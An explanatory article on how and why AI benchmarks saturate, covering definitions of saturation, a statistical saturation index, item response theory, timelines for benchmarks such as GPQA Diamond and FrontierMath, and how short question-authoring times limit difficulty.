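# Benchmark saturation: why tests that people can write in a few hours are soon solved by AI

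## What does it mean for a benchmark to be saturated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each question or task is called an item. An item may be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software bug that the system has to fix.

Most of the systems tested are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, by adjusting billions of internal numbers a little after each guess. They then train it on sample answers and on tasks with checkable results to make good responses more likely.

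*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) breaks an evaluation into selecting the items, scoring each answer and combining the results. Usually the evaluator runs the system on every item, gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and takes the average. A system that gets 180 of 200 items right scores 90%. Some benchmark authors also give the items to people to get a human baseline, which depends heavily on who those people are.

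Scores on a new benchmark tend to start low and climb as developers release better systems. Eventually the best systems may all score so high that the benchmark no longer shows which is better, and researchers then call it saturated. Their definitions vary, so a benchmark can be saturated under one but not another.

### Three definitions

The simplest definition uses a fixed threshold. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) count a benchmark as saturated once any model has reached 80% accuracy on it. They collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks, and 27 were saturated by this definition.

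A saturation threshold is easy to apply because it needs only one number, but the choice of number is arbitrary. In 2023 an expert interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* put the point where "we cannot do much better" at 80 to 90%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, complained of benchmarks on which models score above 90%. The same score can also reflect different amounts of knowledge on different tests. A system that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80% on a test with four options per question, but it would have to know 80% of the answers to get that score on a test with written answers. Faulty questions can also keep the highest attainable score (the noise ceiling) well below 100%.

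Other researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best system matches the human baseline. A lay reader can understand this comparison, but many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. It found that 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the 101 stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

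A benchmark may have several human baselines. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, lists a baseline of 65% for experts with doctorates in the subject, 74% after discounting their clear mistakes, and 81.3% for experts on a subset called Diamond. "Human level" on GPQA could therefore mean any of these figures. The Diamond figure is also inflated because the subset's compilers kept questions that expert checkers had answered correctly.

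In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation by a benchmark's purpose, which is to separate stronger systems from weaker ones. They call it the "loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but still some way below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnated. They reject human performance as the yardstick partly because human baselines are patchy, and partly because models that have all overtaken people may still differ measurably from one another.

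### Where the definitions disagree

Whether a model counts as having saturated GPQA Diamond depends on the threshold used. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) ranks 138 entries on the subset's 198 questions. OpenAI's o1 scores 73%, above the 65% that experts scored on GPQA but below the 80% threshold and the experts' 81.3% on Diamond. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp scores 80.8%, above the 80% threshold but slightly below the experts' score on Diamond. OpenAI's o3 scores 84.1%, above all three.

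OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.2%, answering 22 more questions correctly than o3. Retiring GPQA Diamond when models reached 80%, or expert level, would have meant losing a test that could still easily distinguish these two models.

By September 2026, the top five models on GPQA scored between 93.94% and 95.45%, a difference of three questions, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. *RIP classic benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, also describes GPQA as "clearly saturated". GPQA now meets all three definitions of saturation, though it met them at quite different times.

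A benchmark can also stop separating the top models before their scores reach a fixed threshold. Akhtar and colleagues found that the top five models on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, scored within 1.09 points of each other at about 79%. Under an 80% rule, LiveBench is not saturated, even though it can no longer rank the models at the top.

### The saturation index

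Akhtar and colleagues quantify their definition by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the gap that chance alone might produce. Here s₁ is the top score and s₅ is the fifth-highest, both as fractions, and n is the number of items. The calculation has four steps.

1. Effective size: m = n^0.5, the square root of the number of items.
2. Standard error of the gap: SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ].
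3. Gap relative to noise: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Saturation index: S = exp(−R²).

The standard error estimates how much the gap would change if the models were tested on a new sample of similar questions. The last step puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. If there is no gap, R is 0 and S is 1. S is 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error and about 0.02 when it equals two.

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88% on a benchmark of 400 items. The effective size is 20. The two variance terms are 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, which add up to 0.1792. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.095. The gap of 0.04 is then 0.42 standard errors, which is R, and S comes to about 0.84. If the benchmark had 10,000 items and the scores were the same, the effective size would rise to 100, the standard error would fall to 0.042 and R would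 rise to 0.94. S would drop to about 0.41, because the same gap is more believable on a larger test.

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when the index is at least 0.7 and "very high" when it is at least 0.9. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has an index of 0.92, and the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, had an index of 0.22 when they measured it, and the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart. The same formula gives about 0.97 for the September 2026 scores on GPQA Diamond.

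The square root in the first step is somewhat questionable because it is a practical compromise, not something Akhtar and colleagues derive. Ordinary statistics would use n itself, but their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the raw count the largest ones would hardly ever come out as saturated. The choice greatly affects the score. In the example with 400 items, using the full count lowers S from 0.84 to 0.03, while ignoring the size of the test raises it to 0.99. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full count, the order of the 60 benchmarks in their study barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index can therefore show fairly well which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular benchmark has passed a given threshold.

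### Saturation and stagnation

The formula has another limit, which its designers acknowledge. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so they use the highest score so far instead. This puts the best model at the ceiling by definition, so the formula doesn't test the second condition for saturation. Five models bunched at 40% would get a high index, just as five bunched at 99% do. LiveBench, at 79%, has an index of 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation, but readers can see that only from the scores, not from the index.

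Whether a benchmark has saturated or only stagnated matters because stagnation can end. In slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, as an example of stagnation. Models' scores clustered well below the ceiling until developers changed how they built the models, and then scores began rising again.

However, some plateaus may be permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to benchmarks of code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks had a high index, but most had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that the right output in a writing task depends partly on information missing from the prompt, such as the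 reader's taste, which no model can recover. The results are consistent with this explanation, but also with a weakness that current models share, and the index cannot distinguish between the two.

### Why an item stops separating systems

A benchmark loses its discriminating power because its items do. The standard way to describe this comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for human examinations. It places the ability of a system, c, and the difficulty of an item, d, on the same scale, and gives the chance that the system solves the item as a logistic curve:

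P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

When ability c equals difficulty d, the chance is one half. It rises towards 1 as c goes above d and falls towards 0 as c goes below it. The number a sets how steep the curve is, and differs from item to item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the curve to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that steepness varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

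Take two systems, one with ability 2 and the other with ability 3, and items with a steepness of 1. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Difficulty of the item | Weaker system (c = 2) | Stronger system (c = 3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| 2.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| 6 | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

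On a hundred items of difficulty 2.5, the stronger system will on average get about 24 more right than the weaker one. On a hundred items of difficulty −1, it will average only about three more, a gap that chance could easily hide, even though the difference in ability is the same. Items of difficulty 6 are no better at separating the systems, because both fail nearly all of them.

The reason lies in the slope of the curve, which is a × P(1 − P). The slope is how much the chance of success changes for a small change in ability, and it is greatest when P is one half, that is, when c equals d. The luck in a single answer has a variance of P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the slope by this variance gives what statisticians call the Fisher information of the item:

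I = a² × P(1 − P)

The higher the information, the more precisely an answer measures the system's ability. Information peaks at a²/4, when c equals d. It is about a fifth of the peak for an item that the system solves 95% of the time, and about a twenty-fifth for one it solves 99% of the time. An evaluator would need about 25 items at the 99% level to learn as much as from one well-matched item of equal steepness.

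As systems improve, the most useful items in a benchmark shift from the easy ones to the hard ones. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability rose steadily over 50 stages of training and calculated the information in each item of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The very easy items carried the most information at the start, and the very hard ones did by the end. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the same property to model benchmark decline. It adds up the discriminating power of all the items, and each item contributes most when its difficulty matches the ability of the best current systems. As those systems improve, the easy items in a fixed set drop out of the sum, and a shrinking group of hard items provides the remaining signal. The benchmark is saturated once the best systems' ability exceeds the difficulty of those items too.

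Item difficulty can also explain why scores stagnate. If 79% of a benchmark's items are far too easy for all the leading systems and the other 21% are far too hard, every leading system will score about 79%, even if their abilities differ. The hard items will start to separate systems only when some system's ability comes close to their difficulty.

The same curve can describe a whole benchmark, with the average score in place of P. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. By contrast, o1 and o3 would probably both get almost perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

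Treating ability as a single number, as above, is a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a benchmark involving images. Two systems with the same total score may well get different items right.

The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a capability scale from Epoch AI to estimate how much precision a benchmark loses as it saturates. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the scale, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The essay notes that the second margin is rough, because its assumption of constant noise fits badly near the top of the curve. It also describes a trade-off in writing a benchmark with a fixed number of questions, such as a thousand. If the questions are all about equally hard, the benchmark will measure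 precisely, but only while systems are near that level. If their difficulty varies widely, it will stay useful over a longer stretch of progress, but its results will be noisier throughout because there are fewer questions at each level.

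## How quickly do benchmarks saturate?

Some well-known benchmarks saturated little more than a year after release, while others took about three years. The table tracks seven of them up to late 2026, in order of release.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Released | Best score at release | When it stopped separating top systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Understanding of English sentences | April 2018 | 70.0 | July 2019: best system at 88.4, above the human baseline of 87.1 |
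| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | 43.9% | 2024: two leading models about one point apart |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | November 2023 | 38.8% | September 2026: top five between 93.9% and 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | August 2024 | 33.2% | February 2026: OpenAI gave up on it, with the best model at 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | Early 2025 | 8% | Not yet: best score 55.5% in August 2026 |
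| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | July 2025 | About 5% | September 2026: best score 97.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Longer software tasks | September 2025 | 23.3% | Unclear: best score 80.3% after eight months |

The release scores for GLUE, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified come from the papers and announcements that introduced them. The dates in the last column are only roughly comparable because they rest on different kinds of evidence. For GLUE, the date is when the best system overtook people. For MMLU, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Their scores were about one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten answer options per question, so MMLU was no longer showing a difference that another test still could.

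The best score on SWE-bench Verified was only 80.9% when OpenAI announced that it was dropping the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, design faults and contamination (the leaking of test items into training data) had left it without a meaningful signal. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Stanford HAI's report, performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to close to 100% of the human baseline in a year. The report gives raw scores of 77.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, both models from autumn 2025.

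GPQA Diamond could have an earlier saturation date. In late 2025, Akhtar and colleagues recorded scores of 82.9% to 87.7% for its top five models. On a test of 198 questions, those scores give a value of about 0.88 on their saturation index, which is already "high". By that measure, the benchmark lasted two years rather than nearly three.

FrontierMath Tier 4 was too hard for many models for much of its existence. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026. Its successor Claude Fable 5, released in June, reached 88%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, so the tier could still separate the leading models. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.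 Epoch AI had revised the problem set since launch, so the scores at launch and in September are not strictly comparable.

Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% at release (University of Sydney, 2026), partly because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could answer. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard with 55.5% and 54.9%.

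### Counts across many benchmarks

Seven famous cases may not be typical. Deveci and Ataman looked at 52 benchmarks and found that models had passed an 80% threshold on 27 of them. Of the other 25, fifteen dated from 2025, eight dated from 2024, and two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, were older tests of video understanding. Deveci and Ataman conclude that models have passed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025.

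The paper's own numbers support a weaker claim. Ten of the unsolved benchmarks came out before 2025, and at most 37 benchmarks on the whole list are that old, so at least 27% of the older ones were still unsolved. The scores date from August 2025, when the benchmarks released that year were at most eight months old, so it is not surprising that many of those were unsolved.

Akhtar and colleagues selected their benchmarks more carefully. They reviewed 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They found two more by searching highly cited papers, then added types that were still scarce, such as multilingual benchmarks,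 to bring the total to 60.

Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its release date, its size, its top five scores, how its makers wrote the items and whether anyone had reported faults. A second person reviewed each entry, and the entries were finally checked for inconsistencies between benchmarks. The 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were very high. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks up to 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. This trend is not statistically significant on its own. If each age group held 20 benchmarks, the difference between 42.9% and 54.5% would be two or three benchmarks.

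Their other main finding is that larger test sets saturate less. This is partly because the index falls as a test grows, even if the scores stay the same. For example, MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions. In early 2026, its best model scored 91.2% and its fifth-best 88.6%, according to Stanford HAI. These scores give an index of about 0.67, just short of "high". On a test of 500 questions, they would give 0.92, or "very high".

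A larger test detects smaller differences, so the advice to write more items is sound. But the correlation can't show that models take longer to master large tests. That would require a measure that leaves out test size, such as the raw score gap between the first and fifth models. The same problem affects the regression in which Akhtar and colleagues combined all the properties. Age and test size were again the most consistent predictors, and the regression explained 88% of the variation in the index. But it used many predictors for only 60 benchmarks, and the index is partly computed from test size, so the close fit is not strong evidence about causes.

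Counting whole benchmarks also misses items that are no longer useful in benchmarks that still work. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23,250 items from 18 image-and-text benchmarks and tested 12 models on them, from five companies and ranging from lightweight to flagship. On 49.7% of the items, the models' average accuracy was above 90%. Since the average includes weak models, the share of items too easy for the strongest ones is probably higher.

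The share of saturated items varied widely between benchmarks. After removing questions that models could often answer without seeing the image, Yuan and colleagues found that 74.1% of the remaining items in CountBench, a test of counting objects, were saturated. The figure was 1% for the science benchmark MME-SCI and zero for ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles.

They then removed the saturated items and those they judged faulty, which left 7,262. The ranking of 27 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98), and the spread of their scores relative to the average grew by 78%. Some of that growth occurred only because the average fell, and the measure doesn't account for the extra noise of a smaller test. Still, the result suggests that the number of items near the models' level matters more than the total.

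### Joining benchmarks on one scale

To compare properly how long benchmarks last, researchers need to know how fast models are improving. No single benchmark can show this for long, because each separates models only within a limited range of ability. The "Rosetta Stone" method of Ho and colleagues avoids this limit by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

To show how the linking works, this example uses the logistic curve from the previous section, with a slope of 1 for both benchmarks and a difficulty of 0 for the easy one.

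1. Model A scores 85% on the easy benchmark. On the curve, this puts its ability at 1.73.
2. Model A scores 20% on the hard benchmark, which means its ability is 1.39 below that benchmark's difficulty. The difficulty is therefore 3.12.
3. Model B has taken only the easy benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability is 0.
4. Model C has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 60%. This puts it 0.41 above the difficulty, at 3.53.

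Models B and C have no test in common, yet they now stand on the same scale, 3.53 units apart.

Nobody knows the slopes in advance either. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores and had a computer search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that gave the smallest squared errors. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which would have been poorly linked to the rest. The units are arbitrary, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, the common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now maintains an index built this way, and its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

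Although the fit uses no dates, the ability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The scale also agrees well with a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Ability on the joint scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with typically 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

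The method is least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so their data come mostly from the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the method therefore overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

### From 10% to 90%

The same curve gives a formula for how long a benchmark remains useful. Let C be the ability of the best model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α its slope and g the yearly growth in ability. Solving the curve for the ability that produces a score s, written as a fraction, gives

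C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

For a score of 10%, the logarithm is ln(1/9), or −2.197. For 90% it is ln(9), or 2.197. To get from one to the other, ability has to grow by 2 × 2.197 / α, or 4.39 / α. Dividing by the yearly growth gives the time in years:

T = 4.39 / (α × g)

The next table shows this calculation for three illustrative slopes and three growth rates. The middle growth rate is the overall trend of 0.55, and the other two are Ho and colleagues' estimates for the periods before and after April 2024.

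| Slope of the benchmark | Growth of 0.352 a year | Growth of 0.55 a year | Growth of 0.689 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 years | 4.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 4 | 3.1 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 8 | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |

The slope depends largely on how widely the items vary in difficulty. Suppose a model solves every item whose difficulty is below its ability, and no others. Its score is then the share of items below its ability, and to go from 10% to 90%, models must cross the middle 80% of the difficulties. They would cross a range of 0.55 units in one year and a range of 1.1 units in two, so benchmarks with a narrower spread of difficulty saturate sooner. Epoch AI likewise reads a steep curve as a sign that a benchmark will saturate quickly.

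The difficulty D does not appear in the formula, so making every item harder by the same amount delays the rise in scores but does not slow it. This fits the results on FrontierMath Tier 4, where Anthropic's models scored below 10% at the start of 2026 and close to 90% by the summer.

The constant 4.39 depends on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well. With that line, the constant would be 0.8 and the slopes would be different, but the time would still be inversely proportional to slope and growth. The formula also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, but guessing can raise the minimum and faulty items can lower the maximum.

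Benchmarks saturate at very different rates. Under the formula, the log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), should rise at a constant rate of α × g. On SWE-Bench Pro they rose by 2.60 in eight months. At that pace, a score would take a little over 13 months to rise from 10% to 90%. The same rise would take about nine months on FrontierMath Tier 4 and two years and seven months on Humanity's Last Exam.

Those last two benchmarks were in use over much of the same period, so a general speed-up in AI cannot explain why scores on one rose more than three times as fast as scores on the other. Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects, and its questions may well vary more in difficulty. Models may also have improved faster in mathematics than in other subjects, and the revision of Tier 4 may have had some effect.

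### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

Stanford HAI's report says that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are now "saturated in months". Its example is Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year. But that benchmark was still far from saturated a year and a half after its release.

The growth in AI ability provides better evidence. Ho and colleagues found that this growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. If that is right, a benchmark with a given slope now saturates in about half the time. The research organisation METR found a similar change in its work on time horizons, whose doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024.

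The estimate is uncertain, however. The speed-up was 1.95-fold, just under the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for detecting an acceleration. When they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average.

Lists of recently saturated benchmarks are weaker evidence, because they leave out benchmarks that haven't saturated. A list made in late 2026 can include a benchmark from mid-2025 only if it saturated within about 18 months, so recent lifetimes would look short even if benchmarks were lasting as long as before. A fair comparison would take all the benchmarks released in each year and count how many saturated within, say, two years. Neither Deveci and Ataman nor Akhtar and colleagues did this, since both took a single snapshot.

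The snapshot by Akhtar and colleagues suggests that newer benchmarks may be saturating faster than older ones did. If benchmarks of every age had the same monthly chance of saturating, and 42.9% saturated by 24 months, at least 75% should have saturated by 60 months. Only 54.5% of the benchmarks older than 60 months had done so.

The gap could also come from how the sample was chosen. Deveci and Ataman observed that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. A study that only includes benchmarks with current leaderboards and repeated use may therefore miss many that saturated long ago. Some older benchmarks may also be harder to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, as still unsaturated after years of use.

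Short benchmark lifetimes are not new. GLUE lasted 15 months in 2018 and 2019, and FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months in 2025 and 2026. But scores rose much further on Tier 4. GLUE scores started at 70, and their log-odds rose by about 1.2 before the best system passed the human baseline. Tier 4 scores started at about 5%, and their log-odds rose by more than 6. People have written tests with much lower starting scores, and models have made the larger gains in about the same time.

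## Why does a short authoring time limit how hard a question can be?

One explanation for these short lifetimes is the short authoring time, which is the time an author takes to think of a question, work out the answer and put both into a form that a computer can grade. If the author worked out the answer in two hours, another person with similar training probably can too, so the solving time is also short. Models keep getting better at longer tasks, and they can soon answer questions that take an expert only a few hours.

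Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The author must know a correct answer, because the benchmark needs an answer key.
2. The answer must be short enough for a program to grade.
3. The author and the reviewers can spend only hours on each question.
4. Such questions tend to need only a few steps from known results, so a qualified person can solve them in hours.
5. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every few months, so models soon solve most questions of this kind.

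### The classic recipe

In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, described the usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks that human experts can do in several hours and whose output is easy to grade. In May 2026 Burnham called this recipe "now obsolete", because models had saturated so many of the science, mathematics and coding benchmarks that followed it.

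Each part of the recipe makes a benchmark cheaper to produce. Authors can write text without special equipment, and a program can mark thousands of short answers in minutes. Questions that can be solved quickly are also cheaper to check. If a reviewer independently solves 500 questions at three hours each, the review takes 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. At three weeks each, it takes nearly 30 years. An organiser with an ordinary budget must either choose questions that experts can solve quickly or accept answers that nobody has checked independently.

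Burnham recommends giving up at least one part of the recipe by adding images, setting much longer tasks, accepting output that is hard to grade, or posing problems that human experts can't solve either. He thinks all four directions are far from saturated but take more time and money. Even so, he believes one person can make an interesting benchmark in a week if it uses images. A short authoring time is therefore mainly a problem for text questions in subjects where models are already strong.

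His verdict doesn't show that authoring time was the cause. The benchmarks he had in mind also share a text format, automatic grading and short solving times, and any of these could have helped models saturate them.

### The author has to know the answer

Test writers normally need to know the answer to each question, so they can't use unsolved problems, which include much of what researchers find hardest. They can ask about the solved parts of an open problem, but those parts are usually the easiest.

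A problem about stable matchings is a good example. Suppose n men and n women each rank everyone in the other group. A matching pairs everyone off, and it is stable if no man and woman both prefer each other to their partners. Some sets of rankings allow many stable matchings. In 1976 the computer scientist Donald Knuth asked for the largest number of stable matchings possible with n men and n women, and nobody has yet found a general answer.

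Mathematicians know the maximum number of stable matchings for a few small groups. It is 10 for four men and four women, 16 for five of each, 48 for six and 85 for seven. For larger groups they have only bounds. The maximum for n men and n women is at least roughly 2.28^n, because known constructions have that many stable matchings. Palmer and Pálvölgyi gave an upper bound in *At most 3.55^n stable matchings* (2020). In *A Sub-3^n Upper Bound on the Number of Stable Matchings*, Kawarabayashi, Wada and Yoneda (2026) found a numerical error at the end of that proof, corrected the bound to about 4.01^n, and then proved a better bound of 2.999^n. For 16 men and 16 women, the maximum is between about 195,000 and 43 million.

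An author who wants to make a closed-ended question out of this problem, meaning one with a single short answer that a program can check, has three main choices:

- Asking for the maximum for 16 men and 16 women is impossible, because there is no answer to put in the key.
- Asking for a proof of an upper bound doesn't give a single short answer, because valid proofs can take different routes and arrive at different bounds.
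- Asking for a set of rankings with about 2.28^n stable matchings works, because a program can count them. But the question now tells the solver that such rankings exist and how many matchings to aim for, which the original researchers had to discover.

The recent progress on the upper bound would be just as hard to turn into a short question. Both proofs reveal a random stable matching piece by piece and calculate how many options remain at each piece. If the logarithm of that number averages at most δ, the number of stable matchings is at most e^(δ × the number of pieces). Palmer and Pálvölgyi used 2n pieces, which gives about 4.01^n with the corrected δ of 0.694. Kawarabayashi and colleagues found a way to use only n pieces, with a δ of 1.2036, which gives 3.332^n. Two more refinements lowered the bound to 3.060^n and then 2.999^n. An author could describe the method with n pieces and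 ask what bound it gives, but that question would leave out the hard part, which was finding the method.

The numerical error also gives question writers good reason to avoid recent research. If someone had written a question in 2025 about the best proven upper bound, the answer key would have listed 3.55^n. A reviewer with an hour to check it would have looked up the paper and agreed. The error went uncorrected for six years, and the right answer is now 2.999^n. Settled results are safer, but they are also more likely to be in a model's training data.

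This restriction applies to benchmarks with answer keys. Programs can check proposed solutions to some problems that nobody has solved, and Epoch AI has built a benchmark of such problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Proof-checking software such as Lean can also grade a long proof, and one mathematician has used it to verify the maximum of 48 for six men and six women. But suitable problems are scarce. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that the bottleneck for the open-problems benchmark was thinking of problems, because each one must be unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program.

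### The answer has to be short

A short answer can take a lot of work to find. The maximum of 10 for four men and four women is a single number, but establishing it took an exhaustive computer search in 1999. The requirement limits difficulty in less direct ways.

First, it excludes work that a program can't judge. Burnham describes a colleague who tried to get AI to do parts of his job at Epoch AI. One task was to analyse a dataset and write an article good enough to publish. Many articles would be acceptable, so no answer key could list them all, and an experienced editor would have to read each attempt.

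Second, a question with one correct answer needs precise wording. The author has to state every assumption that could change the answer, and this often removes a difficult part of the work. A researcher usually has to decide which quantity to calculate and which simplifications are reasonable, but here the question's author has already made those decisions.

Precise grading can also help a model while it works. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, has been developing MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation and can run the original program any number of times, so it can keep comparing its output with the correct output. Models saturated many of the early tasks before Adamczewski had finished building the benchmark, which he had expected to be very hard.

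The hardest task that models could definitely complete was rebuilding a program that converts a text format called Markdown into web pages. The original has about 16,000 lines of code, and Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it, though he calls the guess "extremely speculative". He attributes the models' success to having exact information about what the program has to do and a rough measure of their progress. If he is right, the time a person needs for an easily graded task can overstate how hard the task is for a model.

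### Prizes and reviewers

Humanity's Last Exam asked experts around the world to contribute questions and offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. These prizes rewarded contributors for sending in several decent questions instead of putting all their time into an excellent one.

An author with 20 free hours could spend them all on one excellent question, with a 30% chance of winning $5,000, a 50% chance of winning $500, and a 20% chance of winning nothing. All the probabilities here are illustrative. The expected prize is 0.3 × $5,000 + 0.5 × $500 = $1,750.

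Alternatively, the author could write ten ordinary questions, spending two hours on each. If each question has a 1% chance of winning $5,000 and a 30% chance of winning $500, it is worth $200 on average, and the ten together are worth $2,000. If their chances are independent, the probability that none wins anything is 0.69^10, or about 2%.

With these numbers, the ordinary questions pay more on average and carry less risk. The excellent question would have a higher expected prize only if its chance of winning $5,000 were above 35%. Few authors could be that confident of writing one of the best 50 questions in a worldwide competition, and someone who dislikes risk would want even better odds.

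The prize rules show which strategy paid, but there is little direct evidence of which one contributors chose. About five serious contributors reportedly sent in questions they already had on hand that were easy to state and solve, but five people are too few to represent the whole group. Many of the questions were probably harder than this, since models were still far from saturating the benchmark a year and a half after its release.

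Reviewers also had little time. To judge how hard a mathematics question is, a reviewer needs to know whether its solution uses a standard technique or an unusual trick, and whether its technical terms take an afternoon or years to understand. Both are hard to judge even for an expert in a neighbouring field, but anyone can quickly see how much jargon a question contains.

Reviewers who use jargon as a rough guide to difficulty will tend to accept too many easy questions with difficult vocabulary, and they will reject some hard questions that look simple. The mathematician Paul Erdős, for example, was famous for problems that take a sentence or two to state but resisted experts for decades. Jargon is an especially poor guide to what language models find difficult, because their training data repeatedly defines most technical terms. However, the organisers also checked difficulty by rejecting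 questions that leading models could already answer.

### How much time a longer question buys

Even with better incentives, extra work would delay saturation less than one might expect. This follows from the way the time horizon grows. If a model's 50% time horizon is one hour, it has even odds of completing tasks that take skilled people an hour. Let H be the horizon today, d the time it takes to double and L the solving time of a new question. Models reach even odds on the question after

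t = d × log₂(L / H)

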